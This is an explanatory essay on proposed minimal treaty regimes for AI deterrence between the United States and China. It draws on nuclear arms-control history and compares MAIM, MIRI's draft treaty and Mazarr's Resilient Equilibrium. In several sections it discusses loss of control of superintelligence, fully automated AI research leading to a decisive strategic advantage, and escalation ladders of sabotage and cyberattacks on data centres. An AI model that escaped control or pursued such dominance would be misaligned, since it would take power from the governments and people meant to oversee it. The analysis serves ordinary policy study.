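# Minimal treaty regimes for AI deterrence between great powers

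## Nuclear deterrence, its treaties and the terms of the AI debate

A minimal treaty regime for AI deterrence is a proposed arrangement among great powers, above all the United States and China, to stop any one of them from using advanced artificial intelligence to dominate the others. It would rely mainly on what each state could do to its rivals, with at most a few narrow agreements. Supporters take the nuclear balance of the Cold War as their model. For decades, the United States and the Soviet Union held each other's cities at risk while signing a fairly short list of treaties. Critics interpret this history differently, and much of the disagreement is about how much of the nuclear peace came from the weapons alone and how much from the treaties.

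### How nuclear deterrence works

Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect that the act will fail or bring it more harm than gain. Around 1960 the political scientist Glenn Snyder gave these two forms of deterrence the names that strategists still use. *Deterrence by denial* lowers an attack's chance of success, for example by fortifying a border or keeping aircraft in concrete shelters. *Deterrence by punishment* threatens retaliation without making the attack itself harder. The retaliation can hit something unrelated to what the attacker wants to gain, such as the attacker's capital city.

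A rough formula distinguishes deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. If an attack would bring a gain G with probability q, and retaliation doing damage C would follow with probability p, then the attack is worth qG − pC to the attacker. Denial lowers q, while punishment raises p or C. The formula leaves out a great deal, including that leaders misread each other and that doing nothing can also bring harm to a state that expects to be hit first. But it does explain how a terrible threat can fail. If a rival thinks p is near zero, because it doubts the other side's nerve or ability to carry out the threat, even an enormous C does little to deter it.

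With nuclear weapons, the problem was p, since C was never in doubt. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, pointed out in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that a state deters only with the weapons that would survive a surprise attack. American bombers were then based at a limited number of airfields. To deter, a state needs a secure second strike, the ability to absorb the worst first blow and still devastate the attacker. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads and an attack destroys 95 percent of them. The remaining 50 are enough for 50 cities, so the attacker has gained nothing unless it finds and hits almost every warhead at about the same moment. Missile submarines, which are very hard to track at sea, made that close to impossible.

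Once both superpowers had a secure second strike, mutual assured destruction (MAD) was in place. An attacker could no longer save itself by striking first. A side that waited could still retaliate, so neither had to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons on the ground. The economist Thomas Schelling had worried in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that this fear could create a spiral in which each side prepares to strike because it suspects that the other is about to.

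MAD does not protect against mistakes. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, grants that the deadlock lowered the risk of direct confrontation, but adds that any miscalculation or mishap could have led quickly towards annihilation. In the standard example, from 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned.

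### A shared interest between enemies

Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that two states preparing to destroy each other may still both want to avoid an accidental war, limit the damage if war comes anyway, and spend less on preparing for it. Schelling and Halperin used "arms control" to mean any military cooperation between potential enemies that serves those ends.

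Arms control in this sense includes both a signed treaty with inspectors and two governments that each hold back from some deployment because they see the other doing the same. It doesn't require fewer weapons. A state that moves missiles from open launch pads to submarines may end up with more of them and still make both sides safer, because it no longer has to use them early or lose them. Much of the current debate over AI treaties is about whether AI rivals share this kind of interest in mutual safety, and how much formal agreement they would need to act on it.

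### What the treaties did

The hotline agreement came first. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the leaders in Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that committed each of them to run its own end of a direct link, keep it working and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. According to *Hotline*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the American side wanted to reserve the link for emergencies such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary consultation. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped for broader ones. The agreement limited no weapons, there was nothing to inspect, and neither side stood to gain by breaking it. The two governments modernised the link under agreements of 1971, 1984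 and 1988, which the commentary in Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) cites as a sign of the link's importance.

Both superpowers wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which dealt with other countries. It recognised five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and asked all others not to acquire nuclear weapons. Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the bargain in the institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) as one in which other states forgo nuclear forces if the nuclear powers move towards disarmament. The treaty also affirms that every party should share in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

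The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had existed since 1957, took on the job of checking compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It negotiates a separate agreement with each country, and its inspectors then account for nuclear material in the states that have renounced the bomb, to make sure that none has gone into weapons. They do not count the warheads of the five recognised nuclear states. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American group that wants states to ban superintelligence. Its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states down, though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving.

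In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements limiting the superpowers' own arsenals. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, but it did not limit warheads, and both sides went on fitting several to each missile. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut that to one site.

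A treaty against missile defence makes sense because even a modest defence can weaken a state's ability to retaliate. If a state with 1,000 warheads fires them all, 100 interceptors make little difference. If it has lost 950 in a surprise attack and can fire back only 50, the same interceptors might stop most of them. A modest defence is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first, and a rival who sees one being built has good reason to build more missiles to overwhelm it. By giving up such defences, both sides protected their ability to retaliate and could stop adding missiles at some point. Neither agreement of 1972 provided for inspectors on the ground. Each side relied on "national technical means", in practice satellites and other remote sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Silos and large radars are easy to see from orbit.

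Warheads inside a missile can't be counted from outside, so limiting them requires inspections, which the START treaties arranged. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which took nine years of on-and-off negotiation according to MIRI's notes, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Its 2010 successor, New START, cut this to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that New START provided for 18 on-site inspections a year and an exchange of data twice a year. The two countries inspected each other's bases, and no standing body had power over either country.

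### What the weapons achieved alone

The order of events is the best clue available to whether nuclear deterrence depends on treaties. The superpowers got through the Berlin crises and the Cuban missile crisis before they had signed any agreement on the weapons they aimed at each other, so a treaty was not what held them back then. China is a second case. No agreement has ever capped its arsenal, which for decades was a small fraction of the American one, and China and the United States have not had a nuclear war either.

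More recent evidence is harder to interpret. India and Pakistan, both outside the NPT, fought briefly in May 2025. According to SIPRI, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, and both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Deterrence may have kept the war short, but Haggag argues that such a conflict challenges the logic of deterrence, since two nuclear powers were not supposed to bomb each other's bases. The whole record is similarly ambiguous, because nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone without nuclear weapons, and some of the peace may have been luck.

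It seems that nuclear weapons supplied the basic reason not to attack, and that the treaties made the resulting balance less expensive and less prone to error. The hotline dealt with accidents and misunderstandings, which deterrence does not prevent and can make deadlier. The ABM Treaty made a second-strike capability cheaper to maintain, and START let each side count the other's warheads instead of guessing. *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, argues that at their best such agreements provide predictability and spare the parties dangerous and costly build-ups. The NPT addressed a separate problem, which was that a balance between two powers gives a third no particular reason to stay unarmed.

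### The balance after the treaties

Two of these agreements have since ended, which partly tests that conclusion. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it lapsed in June 2002 under its six-month exit clause. He wanted defences against small arsenals such as the one North Korea was seeking. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty of further cuts that had never taken effect. Yet Bush and President Vladimir Putin had signed another reduction treaty weeks earlier, and New START followed eight years later. Deterrence outlived the ABM Treaty, but the dispute over defences continues. SIPRI reports an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the missile-defence system that the Trump administration plans. When Putin offered in 2025 to keep New START's limits for an extra year, he asked Washington in return not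 to build up its missile defences.

New START weakened before it ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). FAS's *The Aftermath* (2026) says Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Such uncertainty is to be expected without inspections.

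New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Washington had not formally answered Putin's offer. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov then told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the old ceilings "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The ceilings now rest on one side's conditional statement, and nobody checks compliance. The United States wants a broader treaty that also covers Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refuses to join talks for now and says that the two largest powers must cut first. SIPRI puts China's stockpile at about 620 warheads; even if it grew past 1,000, it would be only about a quarter the size of the Russian or the American one.

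Diplomacy since then has produced declarations and channels of communication. On the day New START lapsed, the US and Russian militaries agreed to restore a high-level dialogue that had been inactive since 2021. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman still complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

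The effect of New START's expiry on the arsenals is not yet visible, because SIPRI's latest figures describe January 2026, a month before the treaty expired. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, counted about 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles worldwide at that point, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Russia had 1,796 deployed and the United States about 1,770, according to SIPRI figures reported in Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch* (2026). Both totals exceed New START's limit of 1,550, but they don't prove a breach, because the treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead however many it could carry. SIPRI thinks both countries will probably deploy more in the years ahead. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead in loading extra warheads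 onto its missiles if Washington began to expand first. Each country still fears retaliation by the other, but now knows less about the other's arsenal.

### A scale of four steps

A *minimal regime* is a balance that rests mainly on each side's own capabilities, with at most a few narrow agreements and no standing body with power over the parties. The superpowers' position easily fit this definition in 1963, when they had large arsenals and a hotline, and it still fit in 1972. Placing a proposal on a scale helps show how minimal it is.

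| Step | What the parties do | Who checks | Nuclear or chemical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit understanding | Each holds back while it sees the other do so; nobody signs or announces anything | Each side's own intelligence | The superpowers' tolerance of each other's spy satellites in the 1960s |
| Declared pledges | Leaders state in public what they will or will not do | Each side's own intelligence | Reagan and Gorbachev's statement of 1985 against nuclear war |
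| One or two narrow treaties | States bind themselves on a specific point | Satellites, or inspectors whom the parties send to each other | The hotline, the ABM Treaty |
| Comprehensive treaty with an inspectorate | States limit or ban a whole field of activity | A standing international body | The Chemical Weapons Convention |

A minimal regime can use any of the steps above the bottom row. Real cases do not always fit a single step. Russia's 2026 moratorium is a declared pledge by Russia but, at most, a tacit understanding on the American side. The NPT has an inspectorate and almost universal membership, but it did not cap the arsenals of the great powers that sponsored it, so it worked more like a narrow treaty for the balance between them.

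One step can also lead to another. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* says the 1985 statement helped prepare the ground for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which abolished a whole class of missiles, and for START in 1991. McNamara proposes reviving another Cold War idea for AI, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, in which one side makes a small concession unasked, waits for the other to match it and then makes another. Such progress is not guaranteed, and the three leaders repeated the 1985 sentence at Shenzhen with no treaty in prospect.

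### The terms of the AI debate

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers to improve its answers. One can measure the work in arithmetic operations (FLOP) and the hardware in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second. MIRI's draft treaty would use these units to set legal limits, banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and putting every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, under international monitoring. MIRI calls its thresholds best guesses. At full speed, 16 of these chips would need two years to reach the FLOP limit, and 100,000 would need less than three hours. A state that wants to train quickly therefore needs many chips in one place or closely linked, with the power and cooling to match, which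 outsiders could look for.

*Model weights* are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. The comparison with warheads is imperfect because a thief can copy weights and leave the owner's original in place. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and no government can recall these *open-weight models* afterwards.

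*Superintelligence* is AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. MIRI's draft treaty instead defines it as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Waiting for inspectors to observe that ability would be too dangerous, so the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

*Fully automated AI research* means AI systems designing their successors without human researchers. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months might grow very quickly. At the extreme, it could become a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the leader militarily. Strategists disagree about how likely this is, but a government that takes it seriously has a motive to act before its rival gets there. The secure second strike had removed this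 pressure to act first from nuclear crises.

McNamara lists further differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments built nuclear weapons and closely guard them, whereas the leading AI developers are private companies that answer to investors as well as to the state. The United States and China lead in AI, and they have far less experience of arms control with each other than Washington and Moscow do. AI also has potential benefits across the whole economy, from medicine to energy, so states would give up more by abstaining from it than by abstaining from a bomb.

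Strategists have drawn three incompatible recommendations from the same history and terms. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) hold that great powers can deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, with almost no treaties. Others think such threats are too dangerous to rely on, and want the powers to exchange pledges of restraint while each makes its own society harder to harm. MIRI and those who agree with it hold that only a comprehensive treaty with inspectors can keep states from building a superintelligence, which they believe would kill everyone, whoever builds it.

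## The case for deterrence with almost no treaties

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest argument for a minimal regime. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt ran Google for ten years, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that the great powers already have the means to prevent it. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the argument and answered its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

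### From one state's bid to a standoff

The argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone possesses superintelligence endangers its rivals' survival, whether it keeps control of the system or loses it.
2. The rivals understand this, and would rather disable the project than wait to see how it turns out.
3. They can disable it, because large AI projects are hard to hide and hard to protect.
4. Each state therefore expects its own bid for dominance to fail, and has little reason to make one.

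If the owner keeps control of its AI, the danger to its rivals is military. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop weapons nobody else could match. One of their examples is advanced missile defence, the danger the ABM Treaty had addressed. They worry less about any particular weapon than about speed, since the leader could keep fielding new breakthroughs faster than its rivals could respond. A promise of peaceful use would not help much, and they say Russia would take no comfort from one made by the United States.

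If the owner of a superintelligence loses control of it, everyone is in danger, including the owner's allies and its own population. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* says that a superintelligence under control could undermine the security of its owner's rivals, and that one out of control could undermine the security of all states. Governments can therefore disagree about how hard control will be and still want a rival's project stopped. Those that think it will be easy should fear domination, and those that think it will be hard should fear catastrophe. But the argument doesn't apply to a government that regards superintelligence as a fantasy or as something for the next century, because it has neither fear.

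Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fully automated AI research could quickly widen the gap between American and Chinese AI developers, which is probably only months and seems too small to produce dominance. A state that automated its research could expand it far beyond what a rival's human staff could match. They quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on how much AI-led research could speed up progress, and argue that governments can't base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong. They also think the danger of losing control is greatest with fully automated research, because humans would supervise very little of the work.

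*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the team that wrote the paper, asks American readers to imagine how Washington would act on such fears if Beijing were ahead and on the verge of a system that could improve itself. It argues that Washington might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, whether or not it expected Beijing to keep control of the system. Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin could be expected to respond in the same way to an American project at that stage. Hendrycks and Khoja add that this wouldn't require much foresight, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it.

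There is some recent evidence that people in Washington think this way. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) by the former national security official Jacob Stokes, considers what the United States might do if China were the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, his options include sabotage and cyberattack, with missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous. However, a think tank's list of options is only weak evidence of what a president would order, and no evidence of what Beijing would do.

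The case for the third step rests on what AI projects look like today. Hendrycks and Khoja say that leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that their owners can't easily put them underground. They describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and the supply chain for the best chips as fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. A developer could fix some of this, but only by spending time and money that it needs to stay competitive. Hendrycks and Khoja's proposals are largely meant to keep these conditions in place.

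The fourth step applies the formula for deterrence. A bid for dominance yields a gain G with probability q, and sabotage reduces q. Suppose an undisturbed project would succeed 60 percent of the time, and rivals could stop nine out of ten such projects. The chance of success falls to 6 percent, and the state has still spent billions. Since G is something like control of the world, even a 6 percent chance might tempt a reckless government. The argument therefore works only if sabotage is close to certain, or if the lesser steps deter the government before it gets that far.

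### Why a treaty seems unnecessary

None of these steps requires a signed agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the balance can arise "without lengthy treaty negotiations", so long as the powers recognise the situation they are in. Each side watches the other with its own spies, threatens it with its own forces, and holds back because it expects to fail. This arrangement is at the lowest end of the scale from tacit understandings to comprehensive treaties. In TIME, they predict that it will become the default as governments become aware of the possibility.

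Self-interest might also lead both sides to slow AI development under this arrangement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an academic paper sympathetic to the proposal, points out that each side in a race tries to slow its adversary to get ahead. Under mutual deterrence, each side also slows its own work, because going too fast would invite sabotage. The effect is similar to that of an arms-control agreement, but the two sides reach it without negotiating one.

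Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that states will threaten one another's AI projects whatever anyone recommends, and they propose ways to make those threats less dangerous. They say they aren't advocating attacks, and Hendrycks and Khoja complain that many objections to MAIM are really objections to racing for superintelligence. This defence depends on the prediction being right. If governments would otherwise have left each other's data centres alone, a doctrine of preparing sabotage would create a new danger. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and two conclusions, and is among the critics who dispute several of the steps.

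### Pre-emption instead of retaliation

MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction (MAD), which its name echoes. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to destroy the attacker afterwards, whereas under MAIM a rival acts beforehand by disabling the project it fears. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme and describe the parallel with MAD as mainly a teaching device.

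In Glenn Snyder's terms, MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, while the nuclear balance was deterrence by punishment. A threat to punish works only if the victim can tell who attacked it and is willing to hit back. One advantage of denial is that it requires neither, because a state whose project keeps failing has lost its chance at dominance whether or not it learns who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject the argument that MAIM is flawed because sabotage is often hard to trace.

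Pre-emption also brings back the pressure to act first, which secure second-strike forces had mostly removed. A state that waits too long under MAIM may find that its rival already has superintelligence, so it has reason to act early, possibly on poor information. MAIM's proponents accept that this pressure exists, but they attribute it to superintelligence itself and argue that it would be worse without any understanding of what each state may do.

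Their writing for wider audiences sometimes blurs the distinction. In TIME they say that a destabilising project must "provoke retaliation", and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter says the dynamic mirrors MAD. Taken literally, those phrases suggest that MAIM has an equivalent of a secure second strike, which it does not. It is fairer to judge the proposal as a plan for pre-emption, and by a more modest standard of success than the nuclear one. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

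### The case against a moratorium and a monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail, whether the powers paused AI development now or waited until tests revealed dangerous abilities such as advanced hacking. Armed forces want these abilities, so generals would take a test result meant as a signal to stop as evidence that the system was worth having. If neither side could check compliance, each would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue itself. States would also have little to fear from breaking an agreement that was not backed by a threat of force.

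This is a strong objection to a pause that depends on good faith. It has less force against a treaty with inspectors and agreed penalties, such as the one MIRI has drafted, because such a treaty is meant to supply what a good-faith pause lacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to that kind of proposal that wary rivals would probably not accept a halt unless they could already detect and stop violations. In their view, deterrence has to come first because it gives governments a reason to build the means of checking.

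The opposite approach is a monopoly project, in which one state gathers its chips and researchers and tries to reach superintelligence first. In late 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that such a project would need a huge facility that satellites could see and rivals could attack, and that China would not wait for either American dominance or an American loss of control. The project would thus provoke the sabotage it was supposed to make irrelevant and leave its own country less secure. The wartime Manhattan Project faced less risk of sabotage because it was secret and the Soviet Union was then an ally with no means of reaching it.

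American policy has moved somewhat towards the language of monopoly since then. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the president, reports that his executive order on the Genesis Mission, signed in November 2025, described a race for global technological dominance and compared the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order concerns the use of AI in scientific research, so it is not a declared bid for superintelligence. But under the MAIM argument, Beijing's view of the order is what matters, and such language gives rivals grounds to prepare.

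Hendrycks and colleagues reject both alternatives, but they are not neutral about who leads in AI. They want the United States to make more of its own chips, so that it depends less on Taiwan, and to keep powerful AI away from terrorists through non-proliferation. Under MAIM, the powers may still compete in most uses of AI, while deterrence would apply to projects that could give one of them power over the rest.

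### The escalation ladder

A threat to sabotage "destabilising" projects is dangerous if nobody knows what will follow from what. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore describe an escalation ladder, which runs from the mildest response to the most severe:

1. Espionage against a rival's AI projects
2. Covert sabotage
3. Open cyberattacks
4. Physical attacks on data centres
5. Wider hostilities, against targets unrelated to AI

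The milder steps are supposed to make the harsher ones unnecessary, and *Against racing to AGI* notes that the proposal carefully presents physical attack as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja see the intermediate steps as communication. If a state keeps going after a mild response, the next one shows that its rival is serious. The state can then choose a less risky line of research or open its project to outside scrutiny. It can also try to protect the project, but that takes resources away from research and confirms its rivals' suspicions about its intentions.

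This ladder has a wide gap in the middle. Stokes, as TechRadar reports, thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, while a physical attack carries the greatest risk of escalation. A state that has exhausted its cyber options therefore faces a jump from something its rival may tolerate to something its rival may treat as war. Barnett and Scher (2025), MIRI researchers who prefer a worldwide halt, study mutual sabotage as one of four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They recommend a ladder without large jumps in severity and with clear ways back down, as well as emergency channels between governments. They also ask how a state could show that its strikes would hit only data centres, so that the other side didn't mistake them for the start of a wider war.

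States also need some idea of what would trigger escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is fully automated AI research. They give the example of a huge fleet of AI systems that engineers the next generation with full autonomy, which they think would clearly warrant disruption. They consider "AGI" useless as a threshold because it is too vague to shape expectations. They accept leaving some other lines ambiguous at first and letting regular talks between the powers clarify them.

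### Agreements that would steady the balance

MAIM could exist with no agreements, but *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends some understandings between the powers. The most important is that they refrain from hardening their AI facilities against sabotage. This is modelled on the ABM Treaty, which kept both superpowers exposed to retaliation. It would keep data centres exposed to pre-emptive sabotage, so that neither side could expect to complete a bid for dominance.

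The analogy with nuclear deterrence is a good one, but MAIM requires a different kind of vulnerability. Nuclear stability depended on leaving cities vulnerable while keeping the weapons as safe as possible, for example on submarines. Hiding data centres in a similar way would undermine MAIM, because rivals need to be able to reach them. Under MAIM, a state has to leave its most valuable AI projects open to attack, which a nuclear power never had to do with its main deterrent.

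*Against racing to AGI* argues that if the leading projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only ballistic attack would remain as a threat. A worried rival would then have no intermediate options and would have to choose between accepting the project and starting what might become a war, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable. The no-hardening understanding therefore protects both the threat and the option of carrying it out on a limited scale.

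It is less clear how much hardening this would rule out. Hendrycks and Khoja write of avoiding hardening "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation", which leaves room for ordinary security. Some security is necessary to keep thieves from copying model weights. Barnett and Scher describe the target as security strong enough to keep dangerous systems from non-state groups, yet weak enough for states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. They treat it as an open question whether AI projects will end up at that level. It would be hard to engineer, since many of the measures that stop a criminal gang will also hinder a foreign intelligence service.

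Hendrycks and colleagues also want large data centres built far from cities, so that if a crisis reached the fourth rung, an attack would kill fewer people and put the victim under less pressure to retaliate massively. A government can do this without a rival's agreement. Remote sites would probably also make the threat of attack more believable, because leaders who would refuse to bomb a suburb might consider bombing an isolated building in a desert. How reassuring that greater willingness to attack is depends on how much one trusts the rest of the ladder.

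A third proposal is transparency, modelled on the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, which let its members fly unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. Outsiders may find it hard to distinguish a data centre that serves chatbots to consumers from one running fully automated AI research, and if they guess wrong, they may sabotage something harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to ask for more transparency, and they suggest inspections and even joint off-switches. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections, but it is disputed whether any of these measures would expose a breach soon enough. The United States left the Open Skies treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, and China was never a member.

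Finally, the powers could discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that each understood which acts would bring which responses. This is the closest equivalent to the 1963 hotline agreement.

Barnett and Scher offer a longer list, and a condition for judging the items on it. A balance based on sabotage is stable only if

*time to detect a dangerous project + time to disable it < breakout time,*

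where breakout time is how long a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. If detection takes four months and disabling the project takes two, a rival that can break out in eight months is still deterred, while one that needs only five is not. Better visibility shortens detection, and stronger means of sabotage shorten the response. States can also lengthen the breakout time by reducing the infrastructure they have. The measures in the table differ a good deal in how much formal machinery they would need.

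| Measure that Barnett and Scher discuss | What it would change | Fit with a minimal regime |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on data centres in bunkers or on submarines | Keeps sabotage possible and secret projects difficult | Good: one narrow rule |
| Early tracking of the location of all AI chips | Shortens detection | Partial: somebody has to keep the register and check it |
| Red lines written into an international agreement | Makes responses easier to predict | Good: a declaration or a short treaty would do |
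| Joint export controls, security rules and limits on open-weight models | Keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading | Partial: many countries and companies would have to take part |
| Dismantling data centres and chip plants | Lengthens breakout time | Poor: states would want proof before giving up so much |

Barnett and Scher stress early agreements against secret or fortified data centres. Without such agreements, they say, countries may be unable to trust each other not to have hidden projects. They suggest that secret data centres would become much less likely if the world powers immediately began tracking all AI chips. A register can account for every chip only if it begins before anyone has hidden a large number of them. Tracking chips is a larger undertaking than a hotline, but it is much easier to start before a crisis than during one.

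*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim 2026) makes a more recent proposal that would require even less machinery. States would publicly agree to punish anyone who breaks an AI agreement, by more than the offender gained. Manheim says this would reinforce any other agreement without a new mechanism. States would also be telling a future superintelligence what ought to happen to those who built it in breach of their promises. As a deterrent, the pledge has a weakness that MAIM is meant to avoid, because punishment comes after the breach. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could not be punished unless its own AI acted on the pledge.

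### How minimal the regime would stay

Hendrycks and Khoja say that "more minimal forms of MAIM do not require new treaties" but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. In the minimal form, each power watches the others with its own intelligence services, threatens sabotage and perhaps explains its red lines. In the more stable form, inspections and technical checks supplement spying, and states agree on what is forbidden and enforce the agreement by threatening sabotage. "Almost no treaties" accurately describes only the minimal form.

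Hendrycks and Khoja expect the minimal form of deterrence to lead to the more stable one. They argue that although states will not hurry to build verification for its own sake, a state that fears a mistaken attack on its data centres has good reason to prove that they are harmless, and its rival would rather inspect them than guess. Deterrence would create a demand for transparency, and the tools built to meet it would make enforceable agreements possible. This mechanism is plausible, and the superpowers' progress from satellites to on-site inspections lends it some support. However, that progress took about two decades, from SALT I in 1972 to START in 1991, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to hold for only "some years".

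Starting without a treaty also has practical advantages. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which has advised the US government on AI risk, told Liron Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty with China is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to deal directly with each other after a deadly AI accident. But he also says the technology to verify that China has halted doesn't exist yet, so avoiding Senate ratification would solve only part of the problem.

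Barnett and Scher agree that a sabotage regime could develop into something more cooperative. With enough monitoring and limits on infrastructure, they write, it would come to resemble the "off switch" they favour, in which states watch each other's AI work closely and can stop it if necessary. They are less willing to rely on the early stage. In their comparison of four scenarios, they credit mutual sabotage with slowing AI development and needing little cooperation, but rate its risk of war as high. They also warn that even under a perfect balance of power, in which the United States and China could credibly promise never to seek dominance over each other, both might rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons, and either might lose control of it.

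## The case for mutual pledges and resilience instead of threats

MAIM avoids long treaties by having each power threaten the other's AI projects. In February 2026, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr proposed in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the powers keep treaties few but drop the threats. He and two colleagues had already criticised MAIM as not credible and likely to start wars. In his alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, each power promises to leave the other's AI work alone and protects itself well enough that it doesn't depend on the other's promise.

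### Resilient Equilibrium

The strategy begins with the United States and China formally committing not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington would make this official doctrine, explain its posture openly, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate anyone. The two countries could also coordinate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between them, and treats the pledge as a base for further confidence-building.

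A country can do the rest by itself. The United States would learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and build the means to detect loss of control and trace attacks to their source. It would keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind. Above all, it would become more resilient. To protect its AI infrastructure, it would hide, disperse, harden and actively defend facilities, and keep spare capacity. Society as a whole would need far better cybersecurity and disaster recovery, and practice in running essential services when part of a system has failed.

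Mazarr's proposal is a declared pledge backed by unilateral effort, which places it between tacit understandings and comprehensive treaties. It needs less agreement than the more stable form of MAIM, which includes inspections. Mazarr counts on good intelligence to keep both powers calm, but he does not discuss how much harder it will be for each to learn what the other is doing if both hide and disperse their data centres.

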